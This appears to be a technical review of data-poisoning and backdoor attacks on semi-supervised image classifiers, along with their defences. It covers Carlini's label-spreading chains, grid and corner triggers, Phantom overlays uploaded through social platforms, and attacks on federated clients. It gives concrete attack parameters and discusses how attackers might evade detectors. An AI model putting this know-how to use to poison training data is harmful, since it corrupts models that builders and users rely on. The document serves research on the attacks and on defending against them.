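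Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test and got a negative result. They adapted the chain to plant a backdoor. For each of ten unlabelled images of the attacker's class, they made ten blends between the plain image and a copy with a strong trigger pattern. They hoped the label would spread from the plain images to the triggered ones and the model would learn to associate the trigger with the class.

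The success rate was not high, even though the model gave all 100 poisoned images the intended label. The researchers suspect that the trigger was too faint in many of the blends to teach the model anything. The result does not count against the original attack, because the label spread as Carlini's account predicts and the failure came afterwards. Both ends of these chains also showed the same object, so the label never had to cross from one class into another.

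The evidence for FlexMatch is indirect. Its thresholds are lower for classes that the model is learning slowly, so a chain image that falls just short of FixMatch's threshold might pass. The lower thresholds also admit more correct guesses near the target, so it is hard to say whether they would help or hinder the attack. FlexMatch can be attacked with poisoned unlabelled images, since Shejwalkar and colleagues achieved a success rate of 87.9% against it on CIFAR-10 with their usual backdoor.

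Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, tested how these methods cope with unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes. Such images made up half of the unlabelled set, and no attacker had chosen them. When they came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.3% to 62.5% and FlexMatch's from 79.2% to 64.3%. When they were images of house numbers, FixMatch lost less than one point and FlexMatch almost ten. FlexMatch was more accurate on clean data but lost more from contamination, which fits Carlini's prediction. However, the training runs were short, the contamination was hundreds of times larger than a chain, and the experiment measured average accuracy, whereas a chain is meant to cause one chosen mistake.

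Some pretrained vision models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with captions instead of from pseudo-labels. *Better Safe than Sorry (2023)*, which proposes a defence for CLIP, points out that an attacker would have to caption every image in a chain. Blends that resemble the source but have captions about the target would then act as a weak version of an ordinary targeted attack, which the defence works against. This argument is by analogy and was not tested with a chain. It also concerns CLIP's pretraining, whereas the models in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning* start from pretrained weights and then train on pseudo-labels, and an unlabelled chain needs no captions at that stage.

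## 2021: detecting the chain in the data and in the training record

Fifty chain images among 50,000 ordinary ones are hard to find by eye, but they lie unusually close together, and the model's predictions for them change one after another during training. Carlini built detection methods on both properties. He intended software to pick out a small number of suspicious images, which the model's builder could then review or delete. The reviewer only has to decide, for example, whether a picture looks anything like a dog, not which of ImageNet's more than 100 breeds it shows.

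### Why general defences fit badly

Carlini also considered two existing defences against targeted poisoning and judged both a poor match. Fine-tuning defences continue training a possibly poisoned model on clean data to try to remove the poison's effect. With enough clean data, he expects this to work as well against a chain as against any other attack. But people choose semi-supervised learning because they have few labelled images, so they are unlikely to have a large clean set.

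Later experiments with backdoors support him. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models with the labelled images from the training set, the only clean data available. Besides plain fine-tuning, they tested fine-pruning, which first removes the parts of the network that clean images do not activate. They also tested neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. The table gives their results for FixMatch.

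| Defence | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | SVHN, accuracy | SVHN, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.7% | 82.6% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.4% | 64.0% | 82.3% | 92.1% |

Only distillation made much difference, and it lowered accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) give the same reason as Carlini, that defences designed for supervised learning depend on plenty of labelled data.

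Nobody has run this comparison with a chain, but there is little reason to expect a better result. The labelled set usually contains nothing that contradicts the target's wrong label. Because the set includes the source example, fine-tuning would also reinforce the label that spread from it.

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. At each update, the program computes a gradient for each example, shrinks it if it exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding k examples can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor that grows exponentially with k:

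$$P_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P_{\text{clean}}$$

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. Suppose that ε is 1 and that the target would get the attacker's label by chance 1.3% of the time. One inserted example can raise this to at most 3.5%, three examples to 26%, and four to 71%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee offers no protection. Carlini similarly says that such defences work only against attacks with "fewer than three or five examples". Keeping the limit at 71% for 50 inserted images would require an ε of 0.08.

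An attack may still fail when the formal guarantee against it is too weak to be meaningful. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested private training against actual attacks on supervised models, including in settings with guarantees this weak. Private training stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned example. When the attacker could insert many, it forced them to use more but did not prevent the attack.

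Hong and colleagues trace this benefit to the gradients of poisoned examples, which are larger than those of clean ones and point in a different direction. In one test, they blended pictures of coats into 100 pictures of dresses, labelled them all "dress" and added them to 10,800 clean images, so each label conflicted with part of its picture. The images in a chain are blends too, but FixMatch trains on one only after the model is confident of its label. Its gradient should therefore be fairly ordinary, and limiting the gradient's size would probably do little. The added noise might still interrupt the spread of the label, but neither study tested this.

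### Three pictures on a line

In the basic attack, every chain image is a blend of the same two pictures, so all of them lie on one straight line in pixel space. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in this space with 3,072 coordinates, one for each of three colours at 32 by 32 positions. If u, v and w are chain images in that order, the distance from u to w is the same whether or not one goes through v:

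$$\lVert u-w\rVert = \lVert u-v\rVert + \lVert v-w\rVert$$

For three unrelated photographs, the route through v is longer. With so many coordinates, a third photograph almost never falls exactly between two others by chance. The program has to allow a small error because pixels take whole-number values. It should also ignore duplicates, since a picture and its exact copy are in line with every other picture.

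Carlini calls the blending attack "trivially detectable". Testing sets of three images by trial and error revealed the chain in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. He does not describe the sampling, but a rough estimate makes the time plausible. With 50 chain images added, CIFAR-10 contains about 21 trillion sets of three, of which 19,600 lie entirely within the chain. That is about one in a billion, and testing a billion random sets at two million a second would take about eight minutes. Finding one such set is enough, because it identifies the line against which the program can check every other image.

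The chance of a hit depends on the cube of the poisoning rate and barely on the size of the dataset. Blind sampling should work about as well on SVHN as on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. At 0.01%, only one set in a trillion would be a hit, so the defender would need a more efficient search.

This check works only on images made by blending pixels. Carlini acknowledges that it cannot detect his chain of generated images, which do not lie on a straight line in pixel space. But that chain has a short pixel blend at each end. If either blend contains at least three images, the check should find it, and deleting it would leave a gap that might stop the label from spreading along the chain. He does not report trying this.

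### The largest cluster

To find chains of other shapes, Carlini used agglomerative clustering, the family of methods that bridge points were first designed to attack. He ran a standard implementation on ordinary pixel distances, merging clusters until the smallest remaining distance exceeded a threshold. The chain images ended up together in the largest cluster, and deleting that cluster prevented the attack.

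This is because each chain image is much closer to the next than most photographs are to any other photograph. A suitable threshold therefore links the chain while leaving most clean images single or in small groups. In the clustering attacks of 2013, a few bridge points joined dense groups of genuine data, whereas here the genuine data are scattered and the attacker's images form the dense group.

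Carlini's chains have random gaps, so a low threshold could split one into several clusters, and the largest would contain only part of the chain. Removing that cluster may still stop the attack. His preferred spacing puts most images towards the source, so the largest cluster would probably come from there, and the label could not easily cross the gap left behind. The remaining images near the target would be much like a lone copy of the target, which the model tends to label correctly.

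Deleting the largest cluster is a crude rule, though, because it removes one cluster however many chains there are. If there is no chain, it deletes the largest group of similar pictures, which probably does little harm. If there are two chains, it leaves one in place unless the defender repeats the procedure. Carlini gives no figures for this check, such as how many times it was run or how many clean images it deleted.

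Carlini regards the choice of distance as the clustering defence's main weakness. If the attacker slightly shifted or recoloured the images, pixel distance would no longer group them. A shift of a few pixels changes most of the pixel values but hardly changes what a picture shows. Consistency training teaches the model to disregard such changes, so the model can treat two images as similar even when the pixel distance between them is large. The defender could choose a distance that ignores shifts, but the attacker could respond with another alteration. Carlini calls this "a cat-and-mouse game we want to avoid".

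One alternative to comparing raw pixels is to compare features that a neural network has learned. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did this for recordings of spoken commands. The attacker added a trigger sound to 10% of the recordings of one command and labelled them as another. The defence used DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, to learn features without labels, then clustered those features to filter the data. This reduced the attack success rate from 99.75% to 0.25%.

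A chain would probably not be as easy to find this way. The poisoned recordings had false labels that might not match their clusters, but chain images have no labels. Learned features also tend to bring images of one class together, so a closely packed group would be less unusual.

### Comparing predictions from one epoch to the next

Carlini's other method relies on how labels spread, not on the distance between pictures. An ordinary unlabelled image gets its label from the combined influence of many other images, none of which matters much more than the rest. The attacker designs a chain image to depend mostly on the other images in the chain, so the model's predictions for it should follow the predictions for those images unusually closely.

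For supervised learning, there are rigorous ways to estimate which training examples had the most effect on a prediction for a test input. Carlini wanted to know how one unlabelled training example affects another, and found that a simpler calculation was good enough. After every epoch i, the program records the model's predicted class probabilities $f_i(u)$ for each unlabelled image u. It then takes the change from each epoch to the next:

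$$\partial f_i(u) = f_{i+1}(u) - f_i(u)$$

If u influences v, a change in the prediction for u should lead to a similar change for v one epoch later. The influence score adds up the squared differences between the two series of changes, with the series for v moved by one epoch:

$$\text{Influence}(u,v) = \sum_{i=0}^{K-3} \big\lVert \partial f_i(u) - \partial f_{i+1}(v) \big\rVert^2$$

K is the number of epochs recorded. Despite the name, a low score means strong influence, and a score of zero means that v repeats every change in u exactly one epoch later. In Carlini's printed formula, the last term compares full predictions instead of changes. This looks like a mistake, because his description mentions only changes, so the version here follows the description.

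Suppose that a model gives three images A, B and C the following probabilities for one class:

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first two changes for A are 0.5 and 0.3. One epoch later, B also changes by 0.5 and 0.3, so the influence score of A on B is 0. C changes by 0.1 and 0.3, and the score of A on C is

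$$(0.5-0.1)^2 + (0.3-0.3)^2 = 0.16$$

The score depends on the order of the images. To score B's influence on A, we compare B's first two changes, 0 and 0.5, with A's changes one epoch later, 0.3 and 0. The result is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, so the figures fit the label passing from A to B much better than from B to A. In a real run, the sum covers every class. With only two classes, this doubles each score, because one probability falls by as much as the other rises.

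A low score does not prove that one image caused the change in the other, since a third image may have influenced both. Carlini concedes that separating cause from correlation would require changing the training. The distinction hardly matters for detection, because a group of images that change together is suspicious in either case.

To decide which images to remove, the program finds the five images v with the lowest scores for each image u and takes the average:

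$$\text{average influence}(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{v \,\in\, N_5(u)} \text{Influence}(u,v)$$

$N_5(u)$ stands for those five images. Using several neighbours keeps a single coincidence from making an image look suspicious. If one score is 0 and the other four are 0.02, the average is still 0.016. Carlini found that any number of neighbours from two to ten worked about equally well.

### How well the score separates chains from clean images

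Carlini's main example is a FixMatch model trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 chain images. The clean images had an average score of about 0.02. The chain images averaged 0.00003, and all of them scored below 0.0002. No clean image scored within the chain images' range.

He shows eight more runs, using FixMatch and MixMatch on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the separation was complete in all of them. Nine runs without a failure could still come from a method that fails up to a third of the time, by the usual 95% interval. The size of the gap between the scores is better evidence than the number of runs, because a little bad luck would not have closed it.

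The scores of the chain images are remarkably low. A difference of 1.5 percentage points in one class at one epoch adds 0.015², or 0.000225, which is already above the cut-off of 0.0002. Predictions usually fluctuate more than that over a long training run. Perhaps Carlini divided the scores by the number of epochs or classes, but he does not say so. A builder should therefore look for a gap in their own scores rather than copy his cut-off. The gap may be less clear when nobody knows whether there is a chain, and Carlini does not report how many images the method flags in a dataset without one.

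When the attack failed and the target kept its true class, the method still found every chain image, but it also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, which is 50 images in CIFAR-10. With a chain of 100, a third of the flagged images would be clean. Training on the remaining 99.9% did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and Carlini suggests collecting a few percent more images than necessary to make up for any removals.

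Because deleting all the flagged images loses so little, it is probably safer than having someone review them. A reviewer would reject the obvious blends but might keep the images near either end of the chain, or an entire chain of generated pictures or near-copies.

Genuine duplicates are also what the method comes closest to flagging by mistake. Carlini shows five clean CIFAR-10 images that the method almost rejected, each with the four images closest to it by influence score. In every case, the four were nearly identical to the first. This is expected because a change in the prediction for one copy usually appears in the others. Removing such images has little effect on accuracy because the model can learn almost everything in them from the copies that remain.

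Duplicates could be a bigger problem outside CIFAR-10. People repost popular pictures many times, so a dataset collected from the web may contain large groups of copies, and the method might flag all of them. The builder could remove duplicates before training, but the published results do not show how well the score works afterwards.

The defence roughly doubles the amount of training, because the builder trains once to record the predictions and again after removing the flagged images. Carlini suggests that further rounds might find any chain images that were missed.

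Comparing every pair of images also takes too much computation on large datasets. CIFAR-10 has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which is manageable, but LAION-400M has about 170 quadrillion, so a defender would need a way to find likely pairs without scoring them all. Clustering by pixel distance has the same problem.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Carlini describes the strength of his defences inconsistently. In the introduction to his paper, he says they "partially mitigate" the attack, but later he writes that the influence method can completely prevent it. In his conference slides, he also claims a way to prevent it completely. The stronger wording fits the experiments as far as they go, since the score exposed every chain in the runs he shows. But he designed both the attack and the defence, and the attacker in those runs did nothing to avoid detection.

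An attacker who has read the paper would be a harder test of the defence. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it, and offers it as a baseline for others to improve on. It does have one advantage over the straight-line check, which an attacker can evade at little loss by changing the chain's shape. The label cannot spread unless the images influence one another, so hiding that influence may weaken the attack.

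However, the score only measures influence when the predictions for several other images change by about the same amount exactly one epoch later. A label might be able to spread less regularly. No published experiment seems to have tested the score against an attacker trying to evade it, so it is uncertain how much protection the link between influence and success provides.

It is also uncertain how well detection works against Carlini's own variations on the attack, because he gives no separate detection results for chains of generated pictures or for attacks on pretrained models. The score should work on generated pictures because it does not depend on pixels. With a pretrained model, the label reaches the target very quickly, which leaves fewer informative changes to compare.

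Researchers have since tested other detectors on poisoned unlabelled data, with mixed results. Anti-backdoor learning also uses the training record, but it checks each image separately and flags those whose loss falls unusually fast. It did not stop the backdoor attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues, which had a success rate of 89.3% with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.1% without the defence. They found that the strong alterations in training kept the loss on poisoned images about as high as on clean ones. This result does not directly apply to the influence score, which compares the records of different images and was not among the five defences they tried.

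Another detector, DePuD, trains a deliberately limited model to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones. If some of the unlabelled images contain a conspicuous trigger, the model classifies them as unlabelled with unusually high confidence. *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* reports that DePuD detected an older attack that used a visible square, but missed the paper's own attack, which used faint patterns and whose images scored almost the same as clean ones. The images in a chain share no trigger, so DePuD would have little to detect, except perhaps that they look like double exposures. DePuD's failure against the newer, faint-pattern attack is the kind of outcome Carlini predicts for his own method.

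A detector that finds only a few poisoned images may still be useful. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a handful of examples that someone has confirmed as poisoned and searches the training data for similar ones. Even a few confirmed examples gave the defender a substantial advantage against seven attacks with correctly labelled poison. A reviewer could in principle confirm some obvious blends from a chain and search for the rest in the same way. But the search would again depend on a measure of similarity, and Han and colleagues did not test it on unlabelled chains.

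## 2021 to 2026: other attacks that exploit guessed labels

A chain makes a model misclassify one picture without changing its other predictions. Most later attacks on unlabelled data target many pictures. Some plant a backdoor that makes the model misclassify any picture containing a trigger, and one lowers the model's overall accuracy. Like the chain, these attacks rely on the pseudo-labels that the model gives to the attacker's pictures. Only one of them, an attack on federated training that uses Carlini's idea, is designed to move a label step by step from one picture to another.

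### Backdoors without false labels

In a supervised backdoor attack, the attacker can put the trigger on pictures of many classes and label them all "horse". The trigger is the only thing they share, so the model learns to associate it with "horse". An attacker who can add only unlabelled pictures must instead get the model to guess "horse" for them.

DeHiB, an attack from 2021, uses adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input that flip a model's prediction. The attacker trains their own model on the labelled set and calculates a change that makes this model classify pictures of any class as horses. They apply the change to pictures of several classes and add the trigger. If the victim's model makes the same mistakes, it gives all the poisoned pictures the pseudo-label "horse".

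Shejwalkar and colleagues tested DeHiB with 100 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10. Models trained with five semi-supervised methods put only about 1% of triggered test pictures in the attacker's class. In their main experiments, on four datasets, the attack's success rate was between 0.5% and 3.2%, which they round to 0%. They explain that small disturbances ruin an adversarial perturbation, and semi-supervised training shifts, recolours and partly blanks out every picture. Once the perturbation stops working, the model guesses "dog" for a picture of a dog, so the trigger appears with many different labels and the model learns to ignore it.

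In these tests, the attacker had a random labelled sample from CIFAR-10, not the victim's own labelled set. When Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's set, as DeHiB's inventors had assumed, the success rate rose to 35.8% with FixMatch and to between 10.9% and 22.0% with the other four methods. The alterations were the same in both tests, so success must also depend on how closely the attacker's model resembles the victim's. This fits Carlini's attack on pretrained models, where adversarial examples calculated from the victim's exact starting weights mostly survived the alterations.

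The same study lets readers separate the effect of the alterations from that of the guessed labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran three attacks against supervised training, with and without strong alterations, and against semi-supervised methods. All three attacks put the trigger only on pictures that really belong to the attacker's class. One uses a few small bright squares as its trigger, Narcissus uses an adversarial pattern calculated to raise a model's confidence in the class, and the third uses a faint repeated grid. The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10.

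| Trigger | Supervised | Supervised, strong alterations | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Repeated grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

The attacker poisoned 5% of the data for the squares in the two supervised columns and 0.2% everywhere else. The squares fail under strong alterations even when the attacker poisons much more of the data, because the alterations often crop or cover such a small trigger. Narcissus survives the alterations when its pictures come with labels, but fails when the model has to guess the labels, apparently because the altered pattern disrupts the guesses. A backdoor in unlabelled data therefore needs a trigger that survives the alterations and does not disrupt the guessed labels.

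### A trigger on correctly guessed pictures

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed the repeated grid attack to meet both conditions. The grid covers the entire picture, so cropping or blanking out one part leaves the rest in place. On CIFAR-10, it changes no pixel by more than 30 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker adds it to pictures of the desired class and does not need to know any labelled examples or the type of network.

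The model learns the class from the labelled set and gives most of the poisoned pictures their correct label. It then trains on pictures that all have the label "horse" and all contain the grid. The grid is easier to learn than the horses because it is always the same, while horses vary. In a recorded FixMatch run, the pseudo-labels of the poisoned pictures moved to the attacker's class some time before the backdoor's success rate rose.

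In most experiments, the poisoned pictures made up 0.2% of all training data, labelled and unlabelled, or 100 pictures on CIFAR-10. The success rate was above 80% in 14 of 18 combinations of method and dataset. The exceptions were two methods on SVHN and two on STL-10, with rates between 49.8% and 57.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures never fell by more than 1.5 points.

The grid backdoor depends on correct pseudo-labels, whereas a chain spreads a wrong one, so a defence that corrected every wrong pseudo-label would stop a chain but not the backdoor. To use the backdoor after training, the attacker has to put the trigger on the picture they want misclassified. A chain's target needs no alteration, so the attack can work on a picture that someone else submits, provided that the attacker had a copy of it beforehand.

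Extra labelled data sometimes protected models against a chain, but it did not protect them in the tests of the grid. The attack's success rate stayed above 70% however many labels the model had, and with FixMatch it was almost always above 90%. This may be because the attack depends on the model labelling the attacker's pictures correctly, which more labels help it to do.

Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pictures from 0.1% to 0.5% and found that the attack worked best in the middle of this range. With too few poisoned pictures, the model did not learn the trigger. With too many, the model guessed arbitrary labels for some of them, so the trigger was no longer linked to a single class. They do not explain why a larger share should lead to more wrong guesses. Carlini's chains, by contrast, succeeded more often at 0.5% than at 0.1%.

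### Blends with a trigger

Connor and Emanuele studied how good the pseudo-labels have to be, using blends like those in a chain. Each poisoned picture blends one picture of the attacker's class with one of a random other class, always with the same blend weight α. The attacker then adds the trigger, a small pattern in each of the four corners. The 500 poisoned pictures make up 1% of CIFAR-10. Each comes from its own pair, so they don't form a path from one class to another.

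The victim trained a model with FixMatch, using 250 labels, for 100,000 steps, about a tenth of the usual number. The model reached about 90% accuracy. At α = 0.2, the backdoor worked well on average but poorly for some classes, including cars and ships. At 0.4, it worked well for all the classes tested. At 0.6, it failed, and accuracy on clean pictures began to drop.

According to Connor and Emanuele, the poisoned pictures must mostly get the attacker's label, or the model will not connect the trigger with one class. But some must also be hard to recognise, or the model can classify them by their content without relying much on the trigger. A blend at 0.2 is usually too easy to recognise, at least for classes with distinctive features. At 0.6, the other picture dominates, and because it comes from a random class, the labels are spread across classes.

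They found the same pattern when they replaced blending with adversarial perturbations of increasing strength, which let them compare semi-supervised with supervised training. Without any perturbation, the backdoor succeeded 73.7% of the time against FixMatch and 32.9% against supervised training. With perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels, it succeeded on average 93.6% and 82.6% of the time. At 32 levels, the attack failed against FixMatch but became still stronger against supervised training, where the attacker's labels stay fixed however unrecognisable the picture is. An attacker who relies on guessed labels can therefore distort a picture only so far.

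In Carlini's recorded run, even the chain images beyond the halfway point took the attacker's label. Connor and Emanuele's separate blends had no near neighbours to pass that label on, and at 0.6 most of them did not get it. The comparison is rough, since their pictures also had a trigger and their training was shorter, but it supports Carlini's account that closely spaced neighbours carry the label past the halfway point.

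### A sudden tipping point

The backdoor grew stronger gradually during supervised training, but with FixMatch its success rate stayed low for many steps and then rose very quickly. Connor and Emanuele tracked the pseudo-labels. The share of poisoned pictures that the model confidently assigned to the attacker's class rose steadily to a certain point, and then almost all the others switched to that class in a short time, including some that the model had confidently assigned to another class.

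An example with invented numbers shows how such a jump can arise. Suppose that 200 of the 500 poisoned pictures get the attacker's label from their content alone. Another 150 are less clear, and get it only once the model has learned the trigger from at least 200 pictures. The last 150 are harder still and need 300. The first 200 are enough to convert the next 150, and the resulting 350 are enough to convert the rest. If a slightly stronger blend left only 190 pictures clear enough at the start, the attack would convert only those 190 instead of all 500.

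In a chain, each image takes its label mainly from its close neighbours, so the label takes time to spread. The poisoned images in a backdoor attack all share the trigger, so each one can influence all the others at once. Carlini's influence score, which is based on changes one epoch apart, might therefore miss them. Connor and Emanuele did not test it.

They did show that an attacker can meet the two requirements with different pictures, mixing easy ones, which get the right label, with a few confusing ones, which make the trigger worth learning. In an attack aimed at the class of cars, replacing 50 of 500 unaltered pictures with blends at 0.55 made the backdoor much more effective. In another attack on the same class, using 25 strongly perturbed pictures as the confusing ones among 500 helped slightly, but using 125 ruined the attack.

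Ships were hard to attack in both backdoor studies. With FixMatch, the grid trigger had a success rate of only about 65% for frogs and ships, although the model recognised both classes well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect, much like Connor and Emanuele, that some classes are so easy to learn from their own features that the model can learn them without relying on the trigger. This explanation is more credible because two teams using different triggers agree on it, but neither tested it directly.

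The two studies disagree on how large the trigger must be. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that it should cover the entire picture. Connor and Emanuele got a success rate of 94.5% with a single square of 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 1.4% with a square of 4 by 4 pixels. Full coverage is therefore not necessary, but it may reduce the amount of poison needed. The full-picture grid worked with 0.2% of the data poisoned, while the corner trigger needed at least 0.6% in a test with moderate perturbations. The studies also used different lengths of training and numbers of labels, which may explain part of this gap.

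In a single pair of runs with moderate perturbations, Connor and Emanuele reached a success rate of 99.6% against FixMatch and 59.5% against UDA, although UDA was more accurate (92.0% compared with 90.5%). This fits the view that hard labels, which FixMatch uses and UDA does not, affect how easily a method is poisoned more than its accuracy does. But the grid did almost equally well against both on SVHN (97.1% for FixMatch and 95.5% for UDA), so it is far from certain that soft labels give an advantage.

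### Faint copies of labelled pictures

Knauer, Rieger and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, attacked the model's general accuracy. Their attacker takes an ordinary picture, such as a snake, and chooses two pictures that are probably in the victim's labelled set, say a cat and a tiger. They crop both to half width, put them side by side and lay the result faintly over the snake:

$$m = (1-v)\,r + v\,p$$

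Here r is the ordinary picture, p is the pair of labelled pictures, m is the poisoned picture, and v is the visibility of the overlay. At v = 0.1, a person will probably see only a snake.

The attack works because the model overfits the labelled pictures early in training. FixMatch uses 64 labelled pictures per step, so with a set of only 40, it trains on most of them more than once per step. According to Knauer and colleagues, the model becomes so sensitive to these pictures that even a faint trace of the cat produces a confident guess of "cat". The model then trains on a mostly snake picture labelled "cat". Because this happens early, the mistake also affects how the model labels genuine pictures later.

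Phantom uses only the first step of a chain, in which a label passes from a labelled picture to an unlabelled one that partly resembles it. A chain must repeat this step many times to reach one particular target. Phantom's attacker does not care which pictures get a wrong label or which wrong label they get, so one step is enough.

The step is very long, though. If the labelled picture is the source, an overlay with a visibility of 0.1 corresponds to a blend weight of 0.9. If pictures at 0.9 reliably took the source's label straight away, Carlini's attacker would hardly need a chain, because a few copies of the target with a faint trace of the source would be enough. It seems more likely that only some of the overlays get a wrong label, which would be enough to lower average accuracy but not to control the prediction for a chosen picture. The accuracy figures do not show how many overlays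 the model mislabelled.

There is good evidence, however, that the attack depends on the labelled pictures. In tests with UDA, accuracy was 79.6% without an attack. When the attacker could manipulate 10% of the unlabelled data, accuracy was 79.9% if both overlaid pictures came from outside the labelled set and 67.2% if both came from within it. With four overlaid pictures, only one of them labelled, it was 71.7%. If the overlays did harm only by cluttering the pictures, the unlabelled ones should have lowered accuracy too.

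Knauer and colleagues ran a similar test with Carlini's blends, which are meant to leave accuracy intact. UDA's accuracy stayed at 81.0% even when the blends made up 10% of the unlabelled data, far more poison than a chain needs.

### Through Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest

Social networks compress and sometimes resize the pictures posted on them. To test whether this removes a faint overlay, Knauer and colleagues uploaded poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures to Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, downloaded them and trained models on the downloaded copies. They used private settings so that no one else would collect the pictures. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models. Its last four rows appear to use a poisoning rate of 10%, since the UDA figure for pictures that were not uploaded matches the paper's result for that rate.

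| Unlabelled CIFAR-10 data | FixMatch | MixMatch | UDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.1% | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| 5% poisoned | 83.7% | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| 10% removed, none poisoned | 84.6% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
| 10% poisoned, no platform | 77.1% | 68.2% | 67.2% |
| 10% poisoned, through Instagram | 63.3% | 63.9% | 72.5% |
| 10% poisoned, through Facebook | 76.4% | 63.1% | 74.7% |
| 10% poisoned, through Pinterest | 72.9% | 61.9% | 69.7% |

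The attack still worked after upload to each of the three platforms. It did more damage to FixMatch and MixMatch after the upload than before, and less to UDA. There is no obvious reason for compression to strengthen an overlay, so part of these differences is probably chance. MixMatch also did better with 10% poisoned than with 5%, though the overlays at 10% were probably more visible and should have done more harm. The standard deviation across repeated runs averaged 2.6 points.

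FixMatch's result at the 5% rate needs particular caution for this reason. It lost 5.4 points to the poison, but it also lost 4.5 when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were removed and no poison was added. The other two methods lost 10 to 11 points to the poison and less than 3 to the removal, so their results are much clearer evidence. FixMatch was also the least affected of the three at this rate but the easiest to poison with a chain, so vulnerability to one attack on pseudo-labels evidently does not predict vulnerability to another.

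Knauer and colleagues' upload test used CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels. For Instagram and Pinterest, they joined many of these into one large picture and cut it up again after downloading. The test shows that the overlays survive compression, but not that someone collecting photographs from these sites would pick up enough pictures with overlays, or that the overlays would survive the shrinking of a full-size photograph. No one uploaded a chain, but a chain's blends are less delicate than a 10% overlay and would probably survive compression too.

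The attacker does not have to guess the labelled set very well. When only a tenth of the suspected pictures were in the labelled set, and these correct guesses made up only a tenth of the set, 5% poisoning still reduced UDA's accuracy from 79.6% to 73.7% and MixMatch's from 74.8% to 70.0%. Knowing how finely the victim divides the classes matters more. When the attacker chose overlays by CIFAR-10's ten classes but the victim sorted pictures into only three broad groups, accuracy did not fall at all, because a picture such as an aeroplane with a faint ship over it still gets the correct label, "machine".

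Knauer and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise overlays. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures, it found 45% of the faintest overlays and 86% of those with a visibility of 50%. The second figure matters more for a pixel-blended chain, which has to include images near the halfway point. But the classifier's reported precision implies that it also flagged about 16% of the clean pictures at that setting. On CIFAR-10, that would be about 8,000 clean pictures, and a reviewer would have to find a chain of 50 among them. A detector this accurate would therefore be of little use against a chain without further checks.

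### Poisoned clients in federated training

Liu and colleagues attacked a form of federated training in which the server has 10,000 labelled pictures and each of 100 devices, called clients, has only unlabelled ones. In every round, the server sends out the current model. The clients use it to guess labels for their own pictures, train on the confident guesses and return their weights. The server averages these weights and trains the averaged model again on its labelled pictures.

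Only the client can inspect its own pictures, so an attacker who controls a client can poison them freely. Liu and colleagues use noisy copies of a labelled picture where Carlini used blends. Each blend in Carlini's chain moves closer to the target, but random noise has no such direction. The formula Liu and colleagues use also keeps all the poisoned pictures within a small distance of the labelled one, so it is unclear how the noisy copies would lead to a chosen picture of another class.

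Carlini's success rates are the share of separately trained models on which the attack worked. Liu and colleagues instead gave one trained model 100 poisoned pictures and counted how many it misclassified as the attacker wanted, so similar percentages in the two studies do not mean that the attacks are equally strong.

Their experiments show that the attack works better when the poison is spread across clients. They gave the same total number of poisoned pictures either to one client or to 30 of the 100. At their lowest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the attack on FixMatch succeeded with 58% of the CIFAR-10 pictures when one client had all the poison, and with 75% when 30 clients shared it. At 1%, the figures were 70% and 94%. If the server gives all clients equal weight, one client contributes a hundredth of the average and 30 contribute almost a third, which may well explain the difference. The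 attack was even stronger when each client had pictures of only two classes, as real devices often do. With the poison spread out, the success rate at 0.1% rose to 86%.

For defence, Liu and colleagues have the server choose which clients to trust. It adds up the updates that each client has sent so far and compares their direction with that of its own updates:

$$\cos(u_s, u_k) = \frac{u_s \cdot u_k}{\lVert u_s \rVert\,\lVert u_k \rVert}$$

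Here $u_s$ is the sum of the server's updates and $u_k$ is the sum of client k's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server rejects clients whose result is below a threshold, then weights the rest by their models' accuracy on the server's own test set. A variant compares the distributions of the model weights instead of their direction.

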